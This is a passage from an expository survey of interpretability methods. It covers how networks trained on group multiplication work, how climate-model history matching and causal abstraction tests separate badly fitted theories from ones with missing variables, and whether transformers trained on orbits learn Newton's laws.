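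The researchers had evidence from every stage of the network. Its input weights could have varied in 120 independent directions but varied in only 17, which are the 16 entries of the standard matrix and the single entry of the sign. The traces of these two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Entries of the product ρ(*xy*) accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance in the outputs of the neurons that used the standard representation, but removing that part raised the error from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of a network that gives all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that depended on ρ(*x*) or ρ(*y*) alone made no difference. Networks trained on six other groups gave similar results.

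The weak point was multiplication, because a neuron in these networks can only add two numbers and discard negative results. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how such neurons could multiply, but only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign.

### Tracking cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices. In almost every neuron, *l* and *r* took only a few values, and all elements of a coset shared the same value.

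In one of their examples, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. For this neuron, *l*(*x*) is the value of the place from which *x* moves an object to first place, and *r*(*y*) is minus the value of the place to which *y* moves the fifth object. The sum is zero exactly when these are the same place, so that *xy* moves the fifth object to first place. A positive output therefore rules that move out. A negative sum also rules it out, and although this neuron doesn't detect negative sums, another neuron with the signs reversed can. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and knowing which ones *xy* contains is enough to identify it.

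This also explains why the earlier evidence looked right. Suppose a network scores an answer *z* by counting how many of these 25 cosets contain both *z* and *xy*. That count is the number of objects that *z* and *xy* send to the same place, which equals one plus the trace of the standard matrix for *xyz*⁻¹. The scores will match the traces even though the network multiplies no matrices. The weights will also use few representations, because a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only certain representations.

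Stander and colleagues had further evidence for cosets. In 126 of 128 networks, they could remove every neuron that failed their test for coset structure without changing the accuracy. Neurons that tracked the same coset had similar output weights (an average correlation of 0.81), while neurons that tracked different but related subgroups did not, even though they often used the same representation. They also altered the networks in ways that should damage them only if the coset explanation was right, and the results matched their predictions.

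Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then made the same alterations to networks that add whole numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and zero alone, so its cosets can't help with the task. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Change to the trained network | Reordering five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
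|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100 | 99.69 |
| Replace *R* with the absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88 | 49.80 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98 | 83.17 |

The pattern is the same in both columns, so passing these tests is weak evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues were especially struck that the absolute value reduced the network's error, which the matrix explanation did not predict. But the absolute value also reduced the error for addition.

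*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that networks trained on addition use *approximate* cosets, so the two kinds of network may have more in common than Wu and colleagues assumed.

### How the neurons combine

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. In all the networks they examined, each neuron used one irreducible representation and the weights were constant on cosets. But neither team had worked out how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

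Wu and colleagues' explanation uses a *ρ-set*, a set of vectors that each matrix of a representation ρ only rearranges. For the standard representation of five objects, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, like the corners of a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three. Measuring the five vectors along one fixed direction gives five values *v*₁ to *v*₅, one for each place, which correspond to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. Wu and colleagues also claimed that there is a neuron (or several that add up to one) for each of the 25 combinations of starting place *i* and final place *j*, that all 25 use the same five values, and that the output weight, up to scale, is −1 for answers that move *i* to *j* and +¼ for all other answers.

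We can check that this works. Every answer receives a quarter of the total output of all 25 neurons, which doesn't affect the ranking. Each answer *z* then loses 5/4 of the output of the five neurons that match its own moves. For the object that starts in place *i*, that output is *R*(*d*ᵢ), where

*d*ᵢ = *v*(the place from which *x* moves an object to *z*(*i*)) − *v*(*y*(*i*)).

If *z* = *xy*, every *d*ᵢ is zero and *z* loses no points. For any other *z*, each of the five values is added once and subtracted once, so the differences add up to zero. If the five values are all different, at least one difference isn't zero, so at least one must be positive and *z* loses points. For example, if *x* and *y* both leave everything in place and *z* swaps the first two objects, the values above give differences of −2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and *z* loses 2.5 points.

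The argument fails if different neurons use different values, which the coset explanation allows. Each neuron could still give zero exactly when *xy* lies in its coset, as Stander and colleagues described, but the five differences for a wrong answer would no longer have to add up to zero. They could all be negative, and the wrong answer's score would then not be reduced.

For a single neuron, the ρ-set explanation adds nothing to the other two combined. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has the ρ-set form exactly when it uses one irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup. But the explanation does account for a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained, that their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest suitable ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for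 the other, so a complete set of neurons takes 25 for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation with *compact proofs*, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. They wrote a program that takes a network and a description of what each neuron does, and proves that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. The proof is valid even if the description is wrong, because the program checks everything against the network's actual weights. A wrong description can only make the guaranteed share smaller.

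The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin *M*, the smallest lead of the right answer over any wrong one. In a ρ-set network, the scores depend only on how *z* differs from *xy*, so the margin is the same for every input and a single run is enough to find it.
3. For each input, it calculates an upper limit *E* on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
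4. It counts the inputs for which *M* is greater than *E*. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

Running the network on every input takes a number of operations proportional to *mn*³, where *m* is the number of neurons and *n* is the size of the group, while the program takes only *mn*². Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the reorderings of five objects and compared the methods.

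| Method | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | not given |
| Proof from ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from ρ-sets, the 55 networks with no known departure from the explanation | 91.7% | not given separately |

The times don't include the work of finding the description. The averages also don't show that the bound is near 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. An average of 91.7 percent across 55 networks is enough to produce the overall 50.4 percent, so the other 45 must have contributed almost nothing.

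Those 45 networks departed from the explanation because their neurons did not all use the same five values, some of the 25 combinations were missing, or both. The networks whose neurons did not share the same values also had larger weights and a higher error, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. All 45 still answered essentially every input correctly, so they must make up for the missing structure in some way that Wu and colleagues could not fully explain. The explanation failed more often on other groups, for 48 percent of networks trained on the reorderings of four objects and 78 percent of those trained on the even reorderings of five.

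### What a loose bound measures

The difference between the real network and the idealised one is a model discrepancy, and *E* bounds the harm it can do. A proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves open. For instance, if the explanation doesn't fix the output weights, the proof has to assume the least helpful weights consistent with it. Each such gap lowers *M* or raises *E*, which lowers the proved accuracy. A researcher can't hide a gap by choosing a more flexible map, as they could in a causal abstraction test, because the program compares the description with the network's own weights.

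In the bound for the coset explanation, for example, the idealised networks had a positive margin, but *E* was so much larger that the program could not guarantee any answers. The low bounds for ρ-sets were more useful because they led Wu and colleagues to the 45 networks they had not understood, which ablations and interventions had not revealed.

However, a loose bound can also come from a crude proof. Calculating *E* exactly would take about as long as checking every input, so the program uses a quicker estimate that doesn't account for errors cancelling out. Wu and colleagues accept that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been stronger than necessary. A bound of zero therefore doesn't refute the coset explanation, which is true of the neurons but incomplete. A tight bound is much stronger evidence, but only about the quantity it covers. Even for networks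 with a high proved accuracy, the team could not prove a meaningful limit on the *loss*, which also depends on the network's confidence in its answers.

The bound has to be judged together with the time it takes, because checking every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as competing goals of accuracy and simplicity, and counts an explanation as good if it improves the best available trade-off between them. The method is hard to extend to larger networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle, and explores whether automatically extracted features could do some of that work.

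### What later work has confirmed

Two papers from 2026 support the description of single neurons by deriving it from how networks train. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying *R* and train on every pair. Using an approximation that holds early in training, they proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). They also proved that the matrices describing the neuron's left, right and output weights each have *rank one* (two vectors are enough to build each matrix), and that each matrix is proportional to a product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed much the same pattern in their trained networks.

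The theorem doesn't show how the neurons combine, which was the new part of the ρ-set explanation. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition, He and colleagues proved that a wide enough network gives the right answer the highest score. They rely on experiments for other groups, including reorderings.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset explanations, and describe their own rank-one result as essentially equivalent to ρ-sets. The claim of equivalence seems too strong, because a rank-one matrix can be built from any two vectors, whereas the ρ-set explanation also requires that part of the group leave one of them unchanged. This requirement makes the weights constant on cosets.

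The newer papers also differ on which representations networks tend to learn. He and colleagues found that their networks learned higher-dimensional representations more often, while Marchetti and colleagues predict that networks learn lower-dimensional ones first. These results need not conflict, because the first is about frequency and the second is about order, and the training methods differ. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover which representations a network uses only after training it. Neither training paper explains how the 45 networks that departed from the ρ-set explanation get their answers right.

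## How can one tell a badly fitted theory from one with the wrong variables?

Wu and colleagues could check their explanation of the group networks against every weight, and so found the networks it did not fit. For a larger network, a researcher usually has only a disappointing score, such as 70% accuracy for a probe or 80% of swaps predicted correctly by a causal model. More data or a longer search will help only if the problem is fitting error, but a failed search doesn't prove that the theory has the wrong variables, since the next attempt might succeed.

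Four tests give better evidence. The researcher can refit the theory on different ranges of input, discard bad parameter settings and see whether any are left, look for a pattern in the failures, or give a rival theory the same chance to fit.

### Refitting on different ranges of input

A researcher can divide the inputs into ranges, fit the theory to each range separately and compare the fitted parameters. If the theory has the right form, the same parameters are correct in every range, and the fits differ only by sampling error. If the theory leaves something out, the parameters change from range to range because each fit adjusts them to make up for the missing part's effect in that range. The simple machine's slope, for example, fell from 0.605 at low effort to 0.529 at high effort.

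The drift is detectable only with enough data. With 11 observations in each range, O'Hagan's estimates for the lowest and highest efforts differed by 0.016. The standard error of that difference is √(0.063² + 0.023²) = 0.067, so nobody would have noticed the drift. With 91 observations in each range, the difference was 0.083 and its standard error was 0.022, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

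The choice of ranges matters just as much. Suppose someone trains one linear probe for black discs in Othello only on positions with black to move, and another only on positions with white to move. Both should succeed, but with roughly opposite weights, because a black disc is "mine" in the first set and "yours" in the second. The reversal would suggest that the missing variable is whose turn it is. Splitting the games into early and late moves would not reveal this, because both halves contain both players' turns and the probe would do badly in each.

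Stable values are therefore weak evidence for a theory, because a missing variable may behave the same way in every range. A machine that lost a tenth of its work to friction at every effort would give a slope of 0.585 on every range, even though its frictionless rate was 0.65.

Drift can also mislead, because many sets of probe weights fit almost equally well, so two fits of a correct theory may have quite different weights. For networks, it is safer to fit the probe or alignment map on one range and score its predictions on another. If the score collapses, the theory may lack a variable, or the network may keep the same variable in different activations for different inputs. These two explanations can describe the same fact. In Othello, for example, a map that changed with the player to move would supply the information that the labels "black" and "white" leave out.

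### Discarding settings until none is left

History matching starts with all the settings a modeller considers possible and throws out the bad ones. Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching*, use it to decide whether an error comes from a climate model's settings or from its structure. A climate model is too slow to run at every setting, so they train an *emulator*, a fast statistical model that predicts the climate model's output from a sample of runs and estimates its own error. In the notation used above for calibration, the *implausibility* of a setting θ is

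*I*(θ) = |*z* − E[η(θ)]| / √(*V*_obs + *V*_dis + *V*_em).

The numerator is the distance between the observation *z* and the emulator's expected output at θ. The three variances in the denominator are those of the measurement error, the model discrepancy and the emulator's error. The modeller discards θ if *I*(θ) is greater than 3, because at least 95 percent of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. If there are several observations, the modeller usually applies this cutoff to the largest implausibility.

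The remaining settings haven't been ruled out yet, but they aren't necessarily good, since a setting can remain merely because the emulator's prediction for it is uncertain. The modeller can then run the climate model at some of these settings, train a better emulator and repeat the process. If no settings remain, the model can't reproduce the observations to within the allowed discrepancy, so its structure is at fault.

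Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner, moving at the same speed each time, rolls 10 centimetres on tiles and 6 on carpet. A theory with no variable for the floor must predict the same distance for both runs. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 centimetres and the researcher allows no discrepancy, the run on tiles rules out every prediction outside 9.1 to 10.9 and the run on carpet rules out every prediction outside 5.1 to 6.9, so no prediction remains. If the researcher allows a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the combined standard deviation rises to √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.04, and predictions from 6.9 to 9.1 remain, although all of them are wrong for both floors.

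The verdict therefore depends on how much discrepancy the modeller allows for. This looks circular, because the modeller seems to need to know the structural error before looking for it. Williamson and colleagues reply that a modeller who doesn't know the discrepancy can treat the allowance as a tolerance, the amount of error they would accept, and try several values. They can then conclude that the model can't come within a stated distance of the observations, which is all that most modellers need.

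### An ocean current that tuning could correct

The Antarctic Circumpolar Current was too strong in HadCM3, a climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre. The real current carries about 134 ± 15 million cubic metres of water a second between South America and Antarctica. Slides by Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2013), *Towards quantifying structural uncertainties in climate models*, list this error among five in the model's ocean that experts at a workshop had thought were structural.

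For the 2014 study, Williamson and colleagues varied 27 parameters of the ocean and atmosphere together in more than 3,500 runs. They allowed no discrepancy for the current. Four requirements on global temperature and rainfall removed 56 percent of the possible settings, and the requirement on the current removed nine-tenths of the rest. About 4 percent survived, including some at which the team had run the model and found a current of realistic strength. They concluded that the current's excess strength was probably "a calibration error".

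One of these runs also reduced three of the other four suspected errors: the position of the circulation south of Greenland, the Gulf Stream's flow along the American coast, and the saltiness of the water where it sinks in the North Atlantic. An error remained where the Gulf Stream leaves the coast, which the team attributes to the model's coarse grid. Tuning thus removed or reduced most of the errors that experts had blamed on the model's structure.

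The conclusion about the current is provisional. The team defines an error as structural if removing it introduces more serious ones, and the improved run made parts of the North Pacific more than five degrees too cold. The emulator predicted that 0.7 percent of settings would satisfy the earlier requirements and also avoid a similar cold patch in the Atlantic, but the team could not run the model again to check.

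The study also shows how a narrow search can make a model appear to have a structural error. Modellers commonly adjust one or two parameters at a time. According to the emulator, a modeller who held either of two cloud parameters at a low value would find no acceptable setting, even by varying the other 26.

### A rainforest that would not fit

McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2016) present a counter-example in *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model*. They varied seven land-surface parameters across 100 runs of FAMOUS, a faster and coarser relative of HadCM3, and compared the simulated forest cover in four regions with observations. At the standard settings, the implausibility was below 1.3 for Central Africa, South-East Asia and North America but 3.99 for the Amazon, where the model produced only about half the observed forest cover.

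History matching alone did not settle the question. When the team assumed an observational standard deviation of 0.05 and no model discrepancy, about 12 percent of settings were not ruled out. But most of these were near the edges of the range tested, where the emulator is least certain, and they were compromises that produced too little forest in the Amazon and too much in the other regions. When the team reduced the total allowance for error, history matching ruled out every setting.

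They then matched the model to the Amazon alone and to the other forests alone, in effect refitting it on different ranges. The best settings for the Amazon hardly overlapped with those for the other three forests, which largely agreed with one another. Settings that suited the Amazon put trees on roughly an extra 30 percent of the land in the other tropical regions. This is much stronger evidence of a structural error than the first match, because it shows why some settings survived that match.

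McNeall and colleagues suggested two possible causes. Real Amazon trees may reach deep water through roots that the model lacks, or the model's atmosphere may make the region too hot and dry. In the second case, the fault would lie in the land model's climate input, not in the land model.

McNeall, Williams and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator* (2020). They had the temperature and rainfall in each region from the same 100 runs. They trained one emulator on all three tropical forests, using local temperature and rainfall as inputs along with the seven land parameters. This nearly halved the emulator's typical error. They then kept the land parameters at their standard settings and replaced the model's temperature and rainfall with the observed values. The table shows the error in the share of land under forest.

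| Forest | Error with the model's own climate | Error with the observed climate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Central Africa | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| South-East Asia | +0.10 | +0.07 |

Even with almost no allowance for error, the implausibility of the standard settings for the Amazon fell from nearly 7 to 1.3. The share of settings acceptable for all three forests rose from 1.9 percent to 28 percent. McNeall and colleagues conclude that the hot, dry climate is enough to explain the poor fit without assuming a further structural error in the land model.

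That seems right, but the correction doesn't rule out errors in the land model. The fit for Central Africa got worse, perhaps because few runs had a climate like the real one there. The team also accepts that a missing process such as deep rooting may still play a smaller part. Forests return water to the air, so if the land model grows too few trees because of its own errors, the missing forest causes some of the drought, and correcting the rainfall hides part of the land model's error. The emulator can't separate the two effects.

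A theory of a network can fail for the same reason. Suppose a theory explains how the robot's steering depends on its distance from the wall, and the researcher tests it with the true distance. If the network's estimate of that distance is wrong, the theory will predict the steering badly even if its steering rule is correct. The researcher could correct for this by using the distance that a probe decodes from the network's activations, as the observed climate did for the forests.

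### How the rule would apply to alignment maps

For a causal abstraction test, the setting θ is the alignment map. The step from climate models to maps is an inference, but the formula carries over easily. If the researcher uses only inputs that the network answers correctly, a theory that holds exactly predicts an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 under the right map. For a map that achieves an accuracy of *p* on *n* fresh swaps, the implausibility is

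*I* = (1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *V*_tol),

where the first term under the root is the sampling variance and *V*_tol is the tolerance. No emulator is necessary, because running the network is cheap. With 1,000 swaps and a tolerance with a standard deviation of 0.03, a map with an accuracy of 0.78 has an implausibility of 6.7, so the researcher discards it. A map with an accuracy of 0.95 has an implausibility of 1.6 and survives. If the researcher has to discard every permitted map, the mismatch belongs to the theory, given that tolerance and that class of maps.

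It is hard to show that every map has failed. The climate teams had at most 27 parameters, whereas choosing one direction among 768 activations involves 767 free numbers, and choosing a subspace of 64 dimensions involves 64 × 704 = 45,056. Nobody can sample such a space thoroughly, so researchers train the map instead, and a poor result shows only that one search failed. They can repeat the search from different starting points and also run it on a network built to follow the theory, which shows whether the search can find a good map when one exists.

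*Feature calibration for computer models* (Xu, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to wrongly reject every setting of a model. When a model's output is a field of thousands of grid points, modellers often compress it into a few patterns taken from the model's own runs. If the real observations are not a combination of those patterns, history matching may rule out every setting even though some fit, which statisticians call a *false terminal case*. Linear alignment maps carry the same risk if the network stores a variable non-linearly. Allowing any map at all does not solve the problem, given Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

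The measure of distance can also be at fault. Xu and colleagues imagine an ocean current as a row of ten 1s along the bottom of a ten-by-ten grid of 0s. A simulation that puts the current in another row differs in 20 cells, while a simulation with no current differs in only 10, so the rule selects the model without a current. Interchange intervention accuracy is similarly crude, because an answer that moves most of the way towards the prediction counts the same as one that doesn't move.

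Finally, the climate teams compared each region or quantity separately, whereas the accuracy above is an average over all inputs. A theory that fails completely on one input in twenty can still average 0.95 and not be ruled out. Taking the worst score over several groups of inputs would reveal the failure, but the researcher has to know which inputs belong together. McNeall and colleagues also warn that more comparisons mean more chances for one badly judged allowance to rule out a good setting, so some modellers use the second or third largest implausibility instead of the largest.

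### Looking for a pattern in the failures

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, let the swaps themselves determine the groups. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the theory.
2. Choose a theory and find a candidate alignment map by any standard method.
3. Swap the variable between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if the theory predicts both results. Then search for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs are linked.
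4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the groups are not an accident of the sample, and the features it uses help to describe the boundary.

They tried it on a version of GPT-2, a small language model, which they had trained to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are each true half of the time. The model was right 99.7 percent of the time. They deliberately began with a theory too crude to be right, whose only variable was the answer itself. Their search found a near-perfect match at the end of the network, and an earlier place where this theory had an accuracy of about 0.78.

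By itself, that number could mean a noisy map or a wrong theory. But the inputs split into two groups, with most swaps succeeding within each group and far fewer between them. "A and B" was false in one group and true in the other. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a place in the network that holds only C appears to hold the answer.

We can check how much of the failure this explains. Suppose the place holds C and nothing else. After a swap, the network combines C from the source with "A and B" from the base, while the crude theory predicts the source's answer. If C is true in the source, both give "true". If C is false, they agree only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs. Since "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, the probability of this is (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The expected accuracy is therefore

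0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81,

which is close to the measured 0.78. One missing variable accounts for nearly all the failures, leaving little for the map to answer for.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the theory as a separate variable. They searched for it and located it almost perfectly at one place and less well at an earlier one. Sorting the inputs again at the earlier place separated A from B, so they had recovered the whole formula starting from only the answer. The result also counts against a rival formula, "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer to every puzzle but never computes "A and B".

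In a harder example, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered questions about who did what. The theory was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24 percent of pairs were linked overall, but the theory worked well for the first three statements and the last, and badly for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out a group of new inputs on which the theory was 98 percent accurate. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position, so the method recovered a known answer. The method shows where the position theory fails, but not how the model finds the middle statements.

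### When a pattern in the failures misleads

A group of inputs can score well simply because the theory predicts that swaps within it won't change the answer. In the logic puzzle, the answer is "true" whenever "A and B" is true, whatever C is. A swap between two such inputs would therefore succeed even at a place in the network that has nothing to do with the puzzle. Only the other group, in which changing C should change the answer, tests the map.

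The same objection applies more strongly to another experiment in the paper, which tried to isolate how Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was only 14.3 percent, but it was around 98 percent within groups dominated by English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so these successes are little evidence that the map found anything. Li and colleagues conclude that the map fails to represent language in general. A researcher could avoid the problem by counting only swaps that should change the answer.

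A pattern of failures can also come from the map rather than the theory. If the researcher trained the map on few inputs of one kind, failures may cluster among those inputs even though the theory is sound. Retraining the map with more of them would then remove the cluster. Retraining can't help in the logic puzzle, because no map can recover the other two facts from a place that holds only C.

The method also depends on the researcher, who has to choose the task and the first theory, and then recognise what the inputs in a group have in common. The experiments mostly involved theories with a single variable, and Li and colleagues expect large, clean groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

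### Giving different inputs different theories

Once the inputs separate into groups, a researcher may find that each group needs its own theory. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) build causal models that can use different theories for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One simple theory is that the network first adds X and Y and then adds Z, and two others start with a different pair. A combined model chooses among such theories according to the input, and it can also assign an input no intermediate step.

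If a combined model assigns an input a theory with no intermediate steps, that input can't fail a test of the steps, so selecting for accuracy alone would favour models that explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report a combined model's *strength*, the number of inputs to which it assigns a theory with intermediate steps. Requiring higher accuracy generally reduces the number of inputs covered. On addition and a logic task, they found that combined models could cover more inputs than a single theory at every level of accuracy.

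Using different theories for different inputs is reasonable if the network really handles those inputs differently. But a researcher who can pick the best theory for each input will do at least as well as with one theory for all, even if every theory is wrong. The researcher should therefore fit a rule for choosing the theory on some inputs and test it on others. It also helps if the rule makes sense, such as using one theory for the ends of a list and another for the middle. If the rule needs many exceptions, a missing variable is the more likely explanation.

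### Comparing rival vocabularies on equal terms

The tests so far don't require a second theory, but having one often makes a score much easier to interpret. In Othello, the labels "mine" and "yours" showed what was wrong with "black" and "white" only because researchers used the same kind of probe for both sets. Researchers should give each rival theory the same class of maps, number of dimensions and training data, then compare the theories on interventions that weren't used to fit either map.

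Interventions are most useful when the rival theories predict different results. Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 7. If the network stores X + Y, swapping in the source's sum gives 6 + 4 = 10. If it stores Y + Z, swapping in that sum gives 2 + 8 = 10, so an answer of 10 fits both theories. With 9 + 5 + 1 as the source, the predictions are 18 and 8.

Pîslar and colleagues compared seven theories of the addition network in this way. In three of them, a layer still held X, Y or Z separately, in three it held the sum of two of them, and in one it held the total. For each theory and each of the 12 layers, they searched for the variable in a subspace of 256 dimensions. The theories with separate numbers fitted well up to the fourth layer, but by the eleventh only the total did. Between those layers, X + Y fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes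 text from left to right, so Z can't affect its processing of Y. The searches for all three pairs used maps of the same size, so the map is unlikely to explain the difference.

But the theory with the highest score, the total, was the least informative. It had perfect accuracy at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. It predicts that a swap will produce the source's answer, and swapping a subspace that carries all three numbers will do this, because the rest of the network then adds the source's numbers. A perfect score therefore shows that the subspace carries enough information to determine the answer, not that the network has computed it there.

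Pîslar and colleagues infer from the partial scores in the middle layers that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. The scores are also consistent with a quantity that none of the seven theories includes, or with one that a linear map can't isolate. A comparison can only rank theories that somebody has thought of, so the top-ranked theory may still have the wrong variables. One way to check is to sort its failures into groups.

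Maps of equal size don't guarantee a fair comparison either. One number from 1 to 10 has 10 possible values, the sum of two has 19 and the sum of three has 28, so the same 256 dimensions may be more than enough for one theory and too few for another. Universal Dependencies may have had a similar advantage over SUD, whose trees are taller. Repeating the comparison with maps of several sizes helps to reveal such an advantage. Pîslar and colleagues found stable results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, which makes it less likely that size decided the ranking.

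New inputs do not always provide an independent test, since parasite features also passed on new sentences. Only a different kind of intervention, removing the plane that the map had selected, cast doubt on the carry variable in arithmetic addition. Rival theories should be tested with this kind of intervention too, since a map trained only to make swaps succeed has not been trained to pass it.

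## Is the theory wrong about the world, or has the network failed to learn it?

If a rival vocabulary clearly fits a network better than the reference theory does, and no search for a better map closes the gap, the researcher can say that the theory describes the network badly. This doesn't settle whether the theory also describes the world badly, because the gap between theory and network combines the theory's errors about the world with the network's. Running both on more inputs doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each. Someone has to check them against what actually happens in the world.

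### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the theory is undisputed. The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, leaving out only the planets' slight pull on one another. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position (*R*² above 0.9999).

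They then trained the network further on a different task, predicting the force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and sun and *r* is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a computer to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces, a method called *symbolic regression*. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all, and another to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

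Symbolic regression always returns its best candidate, which may well be bizarre when no simple formula fits, so we shouldn't read these formulas as laws that the network has adopted. It is more informative that the fitted law changes from sample to sample. As with refitting on different ranges, this suggests that something is missing.

A researcher who had never heard of Newton might still have trusted the network, because it predicted the planets' positions so well. We know that the network is wrong because Vafa and colleagues wrote the simulator, and we could not have learned this from the network or the comparison alone.

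### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a network might fail to learn, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learning method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. If a network has learned to think of orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities, a little further training should lead it to functions of those variables. The *inductive bias probe* checks this in four steps:

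1. Choose the world model to test, meaning a rule that assigns a state to every input.
2. Create many small data sets in which the required output depends only on the state but is otherwise arbitrary.
3. Train the network further on each data set separately.
4. Compare the resulting networks' answers on inputs that were not in the small data sets.

In one of their examples, an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at the left end. The sequences "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both end at the third position. Suppose each small data set labels every position 0 or 1 at random. A network that generalises by position should give these two sequences the same answer, whichever data set it has just learned from. It should often give different answers to sequences that end at different positions. The probe scores both properties, because a network that answered 0 to everything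 would have the first without distinguishing between any positions.

Orbits have a continuous range of states, so the team measured how well the answer for one orbit predicted the answer for another across 100 data sets, and compared the results with those of a model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

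Results on the other tasks were also weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on the five-position line scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart, although its top prediction was always a legal move. In Othello, training on games left the transformer's score for equal boards at about 0.70 and lowered its score for different boards from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the team trained networks to output the whole board, the networks' incorrect boards often still had the right set of legal moves.

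This result and the 99 percent accuracy of linear probes that decode the Othello board from a network's activations can both be true. Those probes test a fixed network, while the inductive bias probe tests how the network behaves after further training. Even if the activations contain the board, further training may rely on the list of legal moves, which the network has to compute anyway.

A poor score doesn't prove that the orbit network lacked Newton's variables. The comparison model shows that a learner can succeed if it starts with the right variables, but a transformer that holds them among many others might not pick them out during further training. Running the test on a network built to compute masses and distances would help settle this.

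### Forces or ellipses?

Posner and colleagues take the orbit study as evidence that networks often fail to learn mechanisms, and that better tools for examining a trained network would therefore not help. They conclude that researchers must encourage explanatory structure during training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Kepler to Newton*, making three changes to the orbit experiment.

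Liu and colleagues first examined how the network represented coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at the start, so their network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear estimate of a bin's position had an *R*² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions unreliably can't compute reliable distances, or the forces that depend on them. Their new networks therefore received the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

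This caused small errors to grow when a network predicted from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted better than the binned version at every training set size.

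The last change was to the number of past positions that the network could use. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, so for a short time step *h* the next position is approximately

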